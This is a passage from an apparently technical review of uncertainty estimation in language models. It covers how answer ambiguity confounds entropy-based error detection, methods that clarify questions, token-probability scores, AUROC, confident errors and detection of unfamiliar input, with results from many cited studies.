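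Comparing several models does not solve the problem either. Disagreement between models is a standard sign of missing knowledge, on the assumption that models that had learned the truth would agree. But suppose we ask three models for a component of the fire triangle, and one puts all its probability on heat, another on fuel and the third on oxygen. They disagree as much as possible, yet their average gives each answer a probability of one third, which may be exactly right.

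The proof covers only scores computed from the model's distribution over answers to one question. It does not rule out using other evidence, such as the question's wording, the network's internal activity or the answers to altered versions of the question. A person can easily tell from the wording which of the two questions about fire has several correct answers.

### An experiment with known ambiguity

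To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known true distribution. They started with two existing datasets, AmbigQA, which contains questions that people typed into a search engine, many of which have several readings, and MAQA, which contains questions with several correct answers. They reworded each question to ask for a single answer.

They then estimated the true distribution from English Wikipedia. For each correct answer, they searched for passages that contained both the answer and a keyword from the question, and used a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. For the *Frozen* question, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives the shares of 0.67 and 0.33. The final datasets had 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. For comparison, they used trivia questions from TriviaQA, which they treated as having one correct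 answer each.

They tested three base models and the assistant version of each. For every question, they sampled 30 answers, grouped them by meaning and computed how much knowledge was missing. They then checked how well various scores ranked the questions by this amount. A ranking score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. The results for semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning, were typical:

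| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B, assistant | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, assistant | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

A simpler score, the probability of the most likely answer, achieved 0.69 to 0.79 on TriviaQA, 0.49 to 0.56 on MAQA and 0.56 to 0.64 on AmbigQA. Small classifiers trained on the networks' internal activity did slightly better on MAQA, but never exceeded 0.65. AmbigQA was easier than MAQA largely because many of its questions had almost no ambiguity according to the Wikipedia counts. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores did worse than chance, which fits the point that the meaning of entropy can reverse.

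Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. The score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.93 with the 27-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. The researchers' explanation is that small models often don't know any of the correct answers, so their spread reflects missing knowledge. A larger model knows more of the answers, so more of its spread comes from ambiguity. If this pattern holds for models larger than those tested, entropy will become a worse guide to missing knowledge on ambiguous questions as models improve.

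Tomov and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- Nobody has shown that a language model with unlimited training data would match the frequency of facts in Wikipedia. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar results, though, and allowing for error in the counts lowered the ranking scores further.
- Their proofs cover scores based on sampled answers or on several models. For internal activity they have only the experiment.
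- The method assumes that a model gives one answer at a time, not a list.

The study's method can also count knowledge as missing when the assistant has it. An assistant that always answers "Elsa" is always right and may know that Anna is a princess too. But it would be assigned about 1.3 bits of missing knowledge, because the method requires the answer "Anna" a third of the time. Such cases are common, since the researchers found that the assistants' entropy was close to zero on most of the ambiguous questions. So some of what the scores failed to detect was a habit of repeating one correct answer.

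### Predicting wrong answers instead

A different study of the same three assistants avoids this problem by checking only whether each answer is right. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, took questions from MAQA and wrote three matched versions of each:

- a version with one correct answer;
- a version with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War";
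- a version that lacks a crucial detail, so that the right response is to ask for it. For example, a question might refer to "those tournaments" without naming them.

After human checking, there were 539 questions of each type. The score measures how much accuracy improves when a system discards the most uncertain answers first, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The table gives the scores for semantic entropy. The last column mixes clear questions with ambiguous ones and counts any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong.

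| Assistant | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Clear and ambiguous mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Having several correct answers hurt the score for Gemma but not for the other two models. The probability of the whole answer showed the same pattern. So spread may still help catch wrong answers to such questions, despite the near-chance results on MAQA. Those results show that spread is a poor measure of how far a model's distribution is from the true one, which is a stricter test.

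Ambiguous input was more damaging, apparently because the assistants rarely asked for the missing detail. Llama did so in 3.5 percent of cases, Qwen in 0.7 percent and Gemma never. Nearly all the other responses assumed one reading and answered it. Goloburda and colleagues describe cases in which a model's answers follow the same reading every time, so they have high probability and almost no spread even though the input is ambiguous. Inferring confusion from spread can thus fail in both directions, since a model may spread its probability over answers that are all correct, or give a confident answer to a question that nobody could answer without more information.

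### Detecting ambiguity and using it

If developers could at least identify ambiguous questions, they could interpret spread differently for them. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can identify such questions. One of their examples from AmbigQA is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be "anagram" or "dyslexia".

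For Llama-3.1-8B, six uncertainty scores ranked ambiguous AmbigQA questions above clear ones only 54 or 55 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors reached 71 percent with the last layer and 73 percent with a middle layer. The model's internal vectors therefore contain information about ambiguity that barely shows in the spread of its answers.

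This advantage did not fully carry over to other data. On TriviaQA, where a language model had labelled the ambiguous questions, the internal vectors scored 0.54 and 0.56, no better than the uncertainty scores. Classifiers can also rely on shortcuts, such as topics or phrasings that are often ambiguous, so success on one dataset does not prove that the network represents ambiguity itself.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions in TriviaQA at roughly 16 percent, so the dataset that Tomov and colleagues used as their unambiguous case contains some ambiguity.

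The researchers then used ambiguity to predict errors. Their baseline was a small network that turns uncertainty scores into a predicted chance of error. The extended version has two such networks, one specialised in ambiguous questions and one in clear questions, and weights them by how ambiguous the question seems. The answer to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. A baseline using semantic entropy predicted a 73.8 percent chance of error. Another version of their method, which adjusts the error score for predicted ambiguity, put the chance near zero, and the model's answer was acceptable.

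The next table shows results for Qwen3-14B on the same 0-to-1 scale for discarding answers. Mutual information is a score based on how much the model's answer changes when the prompt already contains another answer.

| Dataset and score | No ambiguity information | Predicted ambiguity | Dataset's ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
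| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

Adding ambiguity information usually helped, but predicted ambiguity often helped more than the dataset's labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a graded prediction is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The predictions probably also carry other information about errors, since they nearly tripled the score for mutual information (last row), while the labels did not improve it. The gains from the labels, 0.05 and 0.03 for semantic entropy, are therefore a more cautious estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity helps. Even these may be too high, because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results.

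### Clarifying the question

A more direct way to find the source of spread is to change the input. Clarifying the question should reduce the spread if the question was ambiguous, but not if the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. The impossibility proof does not apply to this method because the method compares distributions for several inputs.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned the idea into a measurement:

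1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question.
2. The model under test answers each version several times.
3. The entropy of all the answers pooled together is the total uncertainty.
4. The average entropy within each clarified version is the part that clarification did not remove. The difference between the total and this average is the part due to ambiguity.

In symbols, with Y for the answer and C for the clarification:

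H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | C)

I(Y; C) is the *mutual information*, which here measures how much the answers differ from one clarified version to another. Suppose two models both give Tbilisi and Atlanta a probability of 0.50 when asked for the capital of Georgia:

| | "Georgia, the country" | "Georgia, the US state" | Due to ambiguity | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows both capitals | Tbilisi 1.00 | Atlanta 1.00 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
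| Model that mixes them up | Tbilisi 0.50, Atlanta 0.50 | Tbilisi 0.50, Atlanta 0.50 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The original question could not separate these models, but the clarified versions do.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, using 200 questions from AmbigQA. Semantic entropy separated ambiguous from clear questions with a score of 0.549, close to chance. The clarification method scored 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.898 when the researchers used the dataset's own. The main weakness was thus the quality of the model's clarifications. Good ones are hard to write because many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two. With model-written clarifications, the score rose to 0.813 on a set of instructions that the researchers had made obviously ambiguous. They also clarified the questions a second time and found much less ambiguity,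 as should happen if the method works.

Clarification helps with the Georgia example, but the method assumes that unclear input is the only source of ambiguity. This assumption fails for clear questions that have several correct answers. The fire-triangle question, for example, has nothing to clarify, so the even split over heat, fuel and oxygen would remain, and the method would wrongly count all 1.58 bits as missing knowledge.

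*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) kept the clarifications but replaced the grouping of answers with a graded measure of their similarity. On AmbigQA, this raised the score from 0.63 to 0.69 for the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, but only from 0.595 to 0.604 for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. Semantic entropy scored 0.53 on Phi-4 and 0.46 on Maverick. Both clarification methods need a lot of computation because they generate ten answers to each of up to ten clarified versions of a question, or as many as 100 answers per question.

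*Rephrasing* a question is an easier intervention, but it tests whether a model is sensitive to wording, which may or may not be because the question is ambiguous. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures input ambiguity by how much the meaning of the answer changes across equivalent phrasings. "Which city is Georgia's capital?" is as ambiguous as the original question, but a model that always assumes the US state would answer both the same way, so the measure would miss the ambiguity. The same framework measures missing knowledge by the disagreement between different versions of a model, so it has the problem that Tomov and colleagues found with comparing models.

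### Ambiguous to whom?

These tests use labels that mark a question as ambiguous for everyone. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong target for deciding what a particular model should do. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question is ambiguous whatever the model knows, but only a model that knows both films has two answers to choose between.

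A model that has learned only one of a question's two correct answers can concentrate its probability on that answer, which gives low entropy even though the question is labeled ambiguous. This may be part of the reason entropy detects AmbigQA's ambiguous questions so poorly.

The researchers' own method, CircleClar, is designed to find the answers that a given model can support. It prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer is correct. The model then answers the rewritten question several times, and the method keeps the original answer only if the model gives it reliably. If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer; if one remains, it should give that answer; if several remain, it should ask what the user means.

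Tang and colleagues tested this on four models, including GPT-5.5. CircleClar recovered the set of answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It was also the best overall at detecting questions that were ambiguous for the model being tested. Most earlier methods, which were developed to detect ambiguity in the question itself, performed close to chance at this.

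CircleClar cannot catch an error that a model makes consistently, because the wrong answer comes back every time. It also misses readings that the model never lists. The study found that AmbigQA's lists of answers are often incomplete or wrong, which raises doubts about earlier results on the dataset. For a more reliable test, it used 100 questions corrected by hand. Some of the weak scores on AmbigQA may therefore reflect faulty labels, though this cannot explain why clarification did much better than entropy on the same questions.

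### Finding the unclear part of a request

Token entropy may be more useful when the output has a fixed format and each part has a known role. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) studies a model that turns plain-language requests into commands for a network switch. These commands consist of *keywords* from the manufacturer's fixed syntax and *parameters*, which are values such as a port name or a user name.

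A request can be unclear about the task or about the values the command needs. One of the researchers' examples is a request for live traffic figures for whichever port connects to the core switch. The task is clear, but the request doesn't identify the port. Another request might give every value but describe the task so vaguely that several commands would fit. The researchers expected missing values to raise entropy on the command's parameters, and vague descriptions to raise it on the keywords.

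They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 941 examples for one type of Juniper switch and tested it on 198 requests, each scored separately for missing values and for vagueness. If a word had several tokens, they used the highest entropy among them. They computed rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the entropy of each kind of word and the matching kind of ambiguity. For each correlation, they used only requests without the other kind of ambiguity, to separate the two effects.

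Entropy on parameters correlated with missing values at 0.43 to 0.54 in most conditions. When the prompt included a template of the command, the correlation rose to 0.85, probably because the template supplied the keywords and the model had to choose only the values. Entropy on keywords correlated with vague descriptions at 0.36 to 0.54. Averaging over five sampled commands worked about as well as averaging over thirty, so the method needs fairly little compute.

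These results support using token entropy to decide what to ask the user, but the paper does not report whether missing values also raise entropy on keywords, or whether vague descriptions also raise it on parameters. Without those correlations, it is unclear how well the method distinguishes missing values from vague descriptions in a new request. The model was also weak, producing exactly the right command only about 20 percent of the time without a template and 67 percent with one.

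The setting avoids several problems that affect free text. Commands have few synonyms, and each request has one reference command. Most importantly, only the operator can know which port to monitor, so when a request omits the port name, high entropy there is unlikely to reflect a gap in the model's training. High entropy on a keyword, however, could mean that the description was vague or, as Alsamarneh and Alhussein acknowledge, that the model is unsure of the manufacturer's syntax. A clearer request would fix only the vague description.

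## How well low probability predicts wrong answers

When a question is clear and has one correct answer, probability spread over answers with different meanings is a sign that the model lacks knowledge. To catch errors, a developer also needs to know how often wrong answers have low probabilities and how often they have high ones.

### Measuring discrimination

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks wrong answers below right ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

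Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and its two wrong answers have 0.70 and 0.30. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher probability in every pair except 0.60 against 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Halving all five would leave it at 0.83, so a high AUROC does not mean that an answer with a probability of 0.80 has an 80 percent chance of being right.

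The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, although warnings are less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a developer flags every answer with a probability below some cut-off, and this catches 80 percent of the wrong answers along with 20 percent of the right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the developer flags 400 wrong answers and 100 right ones. If only 100 are wrong, the developer flags 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so most of the warnings are false alarms.

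### Turning many token probabilities into one score

Most answers have several tokens, and there are many ways to combine their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the answer "The architect of the bridge was Anna Keller." and each word and the full stop is one token. "Anna" has a probability of 0.30, "Keller" 0.95, the opening "The" 0.98 and the other six tokens 0.99 each. The entropy is 2.4 bits at "Anna" and averages 0.15 bits elsewhere.

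| Score | Calculation | In the example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Multiply all the token probabilities | 0.26 | It falls with length, even if every token is nearly certain |
| Length-normalised probability | Average the logprobs and take the exponential | 0.86 | Easy words hide one doubtful name |
| Lowest token probability | Take the minimum | 0.30 | The minimum may fall on a harmless choice of wording |
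| First token probability | Take the token that opens the answer | 0.98 | The answer may open with words that carry no information |
| Mean token entropy | Average the entropies | 0.40 bits | Easy words pull the average down |

Length-normalised probability is one divided by the perplexity, so the two rank answers identically. A sentence of the same length with no single doubtful word, in which every token had a probability of 0.86, would get almost the same length-normalised probability and sequence probability as the sentence with the architect's name. Adding 30 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each to the architect sentence would lower its sequence probability from 0.26 to 0.19 and raise its length-normalised probability from 0.86 to 0.96, although the doubt about the name would not change.

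The token with the lowest probability is indeed part of the name in this example. But a long answer nearly always contains some low-probability token, often because the model could have phrased the next sentence in several ways. The first token's probability works best when the answer is just the name. Even then it can be high when the full name is uncertain, because the model may give "Anna" a high probability but split the probability for the surname between "Keller" and "Weber".

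### Short answers

The best results for token probabilities come from short factual answers. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a score based on the first meaningful token of a greedy answer. They skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", compute the entropy H over the 100 most probable tokens at that position, and rescale it:

first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

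The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. On this scale, the Sunday prompt from the first section would score 0.91 and the near-flat meeting prompt 0.77, so a score that looks high can still mean that the top tokens have similar probabilities.

They compared this score with two alternatives. The first was to sample ten more answers and count how many agree in meaning with the greedy answer. The second was to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Each row below covers 1,000 questions, and the last three columns are AUROCs. The models got most PopQA questions wrong because many of them are about obscure subjects.

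| Model and dataset | Right answers | First token | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |

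The first-token score's lead over the agreement score was statistically clear in only three of the six rows, so the safer conclusion is that the two are about equally good. But the first-token score requires only one answer instead of eleven. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that they mostly measure the same uncertainty. Gabriel and Wang did not test the simplest score, the probability of the whole answer, so it is unclear whether the first-token score is better.

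That simplest score does well elsewhere. Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 methods on Llama 3.1 8B. On questions with one correct answer, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.796, mean token entropy 0.781 and length-normalised probability 0.752. The best method, which compares the meanings of many sampled answers, reached 0.872. (All 16 did worse once ambiguous questions were mixed in.)

Token probabilities seem to predict wrong answers less well in very small models. On one benchmark in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the AUROC for Llama 3.2 1B was 0.62 for sequence probability, 0.63 for perplexity and 0.58 for mean token entropy. This fits the near-zero entropies Mudgal reported for models of this size, though that study had the problems described earlier.

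Token probabilities can also help when the task is mostly guesswork. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price, and checked each answer against the share's movement that day. The model was right 64.7 percent of the time in the fifth of items where it was most confident, but only about 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance, in the fifth where it was least confident.

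Much of a share's daily movement has nothing to do with any one news item, so even a perfect reader of the news would often be wrong, and a gap of 14 points is more meaningful than it may look. In a separate test with overnight news, the researchers simulated buying shares after good news and selling them after bad. Trading only on high-confidence answers raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 4.24 to 5.15. Trading on the low-confidence answers earned nothing. Using the model's stated confidence gave no such improvement.

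### Longer answers and code

The signal weakens as answers get longer. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2025), Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues tested about 30 uncertainty methods on question answering, translation and summarisation with the base models Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They scored each method on the previous section's 0-to-1 scale for discarding uncertain answers, but used average quality instead of accuracy. The table groups outputs by length in characters.

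| Score | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Best measure of agreement between samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

For answers of one or two characters, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, plain token probabilities beat every method that needs extra samples, but they lose most of their value for the longest outputs. The short outputs come mainly from multiple-choice questions and the long ones from other tasks, so the columns differ in more than length. The results also depend on how quality is measured. These figures use a model that checks whether an output supports the reference answer, which resembles how the agreement method compares samples.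 When Vashurin and colleagues judged translations with a different measure, no method was clearly best overall, and simple token scores did best for Mistral.

One way to correct for length is to score each claim separately. Vashurin and colleagues had models write biographies, then used GPT-4 to split them into single claims and label each claim as supported or not. They scored each claim by multiplying the probabilities of only its own tokens. In the bridge example, this would mean multiplying 0.30 by 0.95 and ignoring the rest. For English biographies by Mistral 7B, the AUROC was still only 0.65. A refined score, which accounts for whether the alternatives to each token would change the claim's meaning, reached 0.74. For Chinese biographies by Yi 6B, the AUROCs of the two scores were 0.51 and 0.61.

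When a model works as an agent, taking many steps to complete a task, its average token logprob barely changes with the task's difficulty. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-OSS-120B's logprobs across groups of scientific tasks. The mean was −0.2 for tasks with a well-defined procedure and −0.27 for harder ones, such as working out a molecule's structure, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76.

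In code, one wrong token can break a program, while many differences in naming and layout are harmless. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between mean token entropy and passing the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It was −0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B, −0.23 for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and −0.22 for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. Programs with higher entropy failed more often, but entropy accounted for only 5 to 17 percent of the variation in results.

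The researchers also trained a classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the network's internal vectors, and had the model rewrite its program whenever the estimate was high. On 31 HumanEval problems, this lowered the pass rate of all three models by 3 to 10 percentage points, a loss of only one to three programs each. On 155 harder problems from BigCodeBench, the pass rate fell by 3 to 4 points for two models and rose by 6 for the weakest. A program the model is uncertain about is often correct, and a random new attempt can be worse.

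Rewriting until the program passed its tests raised the pass rate every time, by 6 to 26 percentage points. The comparison favours this method, however, because the same tests also determined whether the final program counted as correct.

### How one early error makes later tokens look certain

Long answers are harder to score partly because each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. In the bridge example, "Keller" has a probability of 0.95 because it follows "Anna". If the architect was someone else, "Keller" is wrong too, but its probability is still 0.95.

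*Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) sets out the difference. The chance that a token is correct has two parts:

P(token correct) = P(correct | previous correct) × P(previous correct) + P(correct | previous wrong) × P(previous wrong)

If we treat the model's probabilities as real chances and assume that "Keller" can be right only if "Anna" is, the chance that "Keller" is right is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.70, or about 0.29. The paper trains a small add-on to estimate how strongly each token's correctness depends on the previous token's.

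The same thing happens across sentences. Once a model has named the wrong architect, Anna Keller, it may go on to give her birthplace and list her other buildings. These details may be true of her, so they have high probabilities, even though they don't belong in an answer about this bridge.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found this pattern in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked unsupported passages token by token. Across models, the first token of such a passage had higher entropy and was far easier to detect than the tokens after it. Someone reading token probabilities should therefore look at where each name, date or claim begins, because high probabilities on the tokens that follow are not evidence that a low-probability first token was right.

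### Confident errors

Some errors have no doubtful token at all. The clearest evidence comes from Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, who looked for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty even though it knows the right one. Their procedure had three steps:

1. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly every time, in one greedy answer and five sampled ones.
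2. They asked these questions again after a different introduction and kept the ones that the model now got wrong under greedy decoding. One introduction imitates a child asking for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.
3. They counted how many of the wrong answers had a certainty above a threshold. They set the threshold where it best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each.

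The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the difference between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. They tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were above the threshold. With the child introduction, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the assistant version, about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma 2 27B made errors with at least as much certainty as the smaller 9B version.

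These errors were not just noise, because the two introductions produced confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27 percent of the questions that had a confident error under either introduction had one under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4 percent.

The 10 to 40 percent figure is a share of errors on questions that the model could answer, under introductions chosen to cause mistakes, so it doesn't show how common confident errors are in ordinary use. It also leaves out a simpler kind of confident error, in which the model has learned something false. The Alice and Bob introduction describes Bob as the weaker student, who needs only to pass, and then has Bob answer, so a high probability on a wrong answer may be a good prediction of what Bob would write. However, the introduction with the child has no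 such character, and it also produced confident errors.

Token probabilities do poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, probably because models have learned errors from their training text. If a false belief is common in that text, a well-trained model gives it a high probability. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) scored answers by their mean logprob. Across three models, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA.

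Sampling more answers doesn't solve this. Mudgal had small models pass a question to a larger one when their sampled answers disagreed, but Gemma 3 1B consistently gave the same wrong answers, so those questions weren't passed on. When Simhi and colleagues tested rules for withholding uncertain answers, the rule based on differences between samples let through more of the confident errors than the rules based on probability or entropy.

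### Misleading context

A false statement in the prompt can also produce confident errors. Zhou and colleagues took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two datasets with supporting passages, and had a language model rewrite the passages to be plausible but wrong. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one.

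When given the false passage, the models answered most questions wrong nearly every time. On questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with the false one, its uncertainty was lower for the wrong answers than for the earlier right ones, even though the passage conflicted with what the model had learned. The drop was largest in Gemma 3 12B.

However, their measure of uncertainty, unlike the usual entropy, depends on the absolute size of the largest logits, so adding the same number to every logit would change it without changing any probability. The researchers also plotted it only for the most confident tokens in each response. The result is therefore indirect evidence about token probabilities.

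One of their examples does show the logits. Without a passage, Qwen2.5 7B answered a question about the US president with "Joe", whose logit was 4.75 above the next one listed, making it about 115 times as probable. When the model was given a sentence claiming that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, its top token was the start of "Oliver", whose logit was 13.24 above the next one, making it more than 500,000 times as probable.

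Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Many systems give a model documents to answer from, and the model should then be confident about what they say. Its high probability reflects how clear the passage is, and the user has to check separately whether the passage is true.

### Unfamiliar input

People also use low probability to detect input unlike anything in the training data. They usually measure the probability of the prompt's tokens rather than the answer's. A misspelled question, such as "waht is teh captial of Frnace", is improbable text, but a model may still answer "Paris" with near certainty. A model may also get "What is the capital of Australia?" wrong, even though the question is very familiar text.

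Low probability is also an imperfect sign that an input is unlike a model's training data. Nalisnick and colleagues showed this for images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. The chance of that sequence is only about 3 in 10 quadrillion, and anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin favored heads more strongly than that. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would rate it as the most normal one. The same detector could also miss text that repeats one common phrase for a page.

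Ren and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models used for summarisation and translation (*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, 2023). Perplexity was an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input, and measures based on the network's internal vectors worked better.

Recent results are mixed. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested whether perplexity could separate five kinds of unfamiliar text from the training data of Pythia-160M, a small model. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.99 for Twitter posts, 0.90 for text about Covid, 0.86 for clinical text, 0.65 for posts from the forum 4chan and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for a collection of reports. Its average of 0.78 was better than older methods based on internal vectors (0.65 to 0.69), but the paper's own method, which also uses internal vectors, reached 0.87.

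*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used the OLMo models, whose training data is public, to check how often the word sequences in a statement occurred in that data. Statements made of rarer sequences had higher perplexity, and the correlation was strong. This is further evidence that perplexity is a reasonable guide to how familiar a piece of text is, though there are exceptions that are hard to predict for a new kind of text.

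Even a perfect test of whether a prompt is familiar to a model would not show whether the model's answer is wrong. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to the problem of detecting hallucinations, but notes that the two problems differ in scale and mechanism. Developers who report "low probability" for a prompt should specify whether they mean the probability of the prompt or of the answer.

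### Consistency and correctness

All the scores in this section come from the model alone, and some researchers think this is a basic flaw. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the most widely used methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. Semantic entropy, for example, is calculated without checking the answers against the facts. In their example, a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia looks just as certain as one that always names Canberra.

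The claim about grouping excludes token entropy and perplexity, but the objection that a model can be consistently wrong applies to any method that doesn't check answers against an outside source. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probability of 0.99 on "Sydney" is no better evidence that the answer is correct than ten samples that all agree.

They also argue that a good AUROC can hide the most dangerous errors. Suppose 80 of 100 wrong answers score below every right answer and the other 20 score above every right answer. The AUROC is a respectable 0.80, but the score misses the 20 wrong answers that users would trust most. The researchers prefer to measure how many errors a system catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1 percent of right answers.

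Different methods also disagree about which answers are doubtful. Chen, Da and colleagues used three methods to pick out the tenth of a set of science questions that Qwen2.5 32B was most uncertain about. Any two selections shared only about 15 to 37 percent of their questions, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Methods that compare samples depend on the temperature as well. Near zero, all samples are the same, so agreement between them is no help in detecting errors.

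A probability score can predict errors without measuring truth directly. An AUROC of 0.80 or more on short factual questions is well above chance. This is because, as the previous section showed, a model with a low average loss cannot be confidently wrong very often on questions with a single answer. Training on largely accurate text therefore links confidence to correctness. The link is weakest when the training text is wrong, the prompt is misleading, or the questions differ from those on which the model's loss is low.

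Chen, Da and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate such averages, and that the link fails for confident errors, where it matters most. This is a strong argument against treating high probability as proof that an answer is right, but a weaker one against using low probability to decide which answers to check first. A hospital that acts on every confident answer needs errors among those answers to be very rare, while an editor with time to check 50 claims out of 500 only needs the 50 with the lowest probability to contain more errors than a random 50.

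Classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors can catch some of the errors that probabilities miss. Zhou and colleagues trained such classifiers using labels for which answers were right. Their best overall version reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for mean logprob. On TriviaQA, where probabilities already worked well, it hardly improved on them. These classifiers need labelled answers, and they may fail on questions unlike those in their training set.

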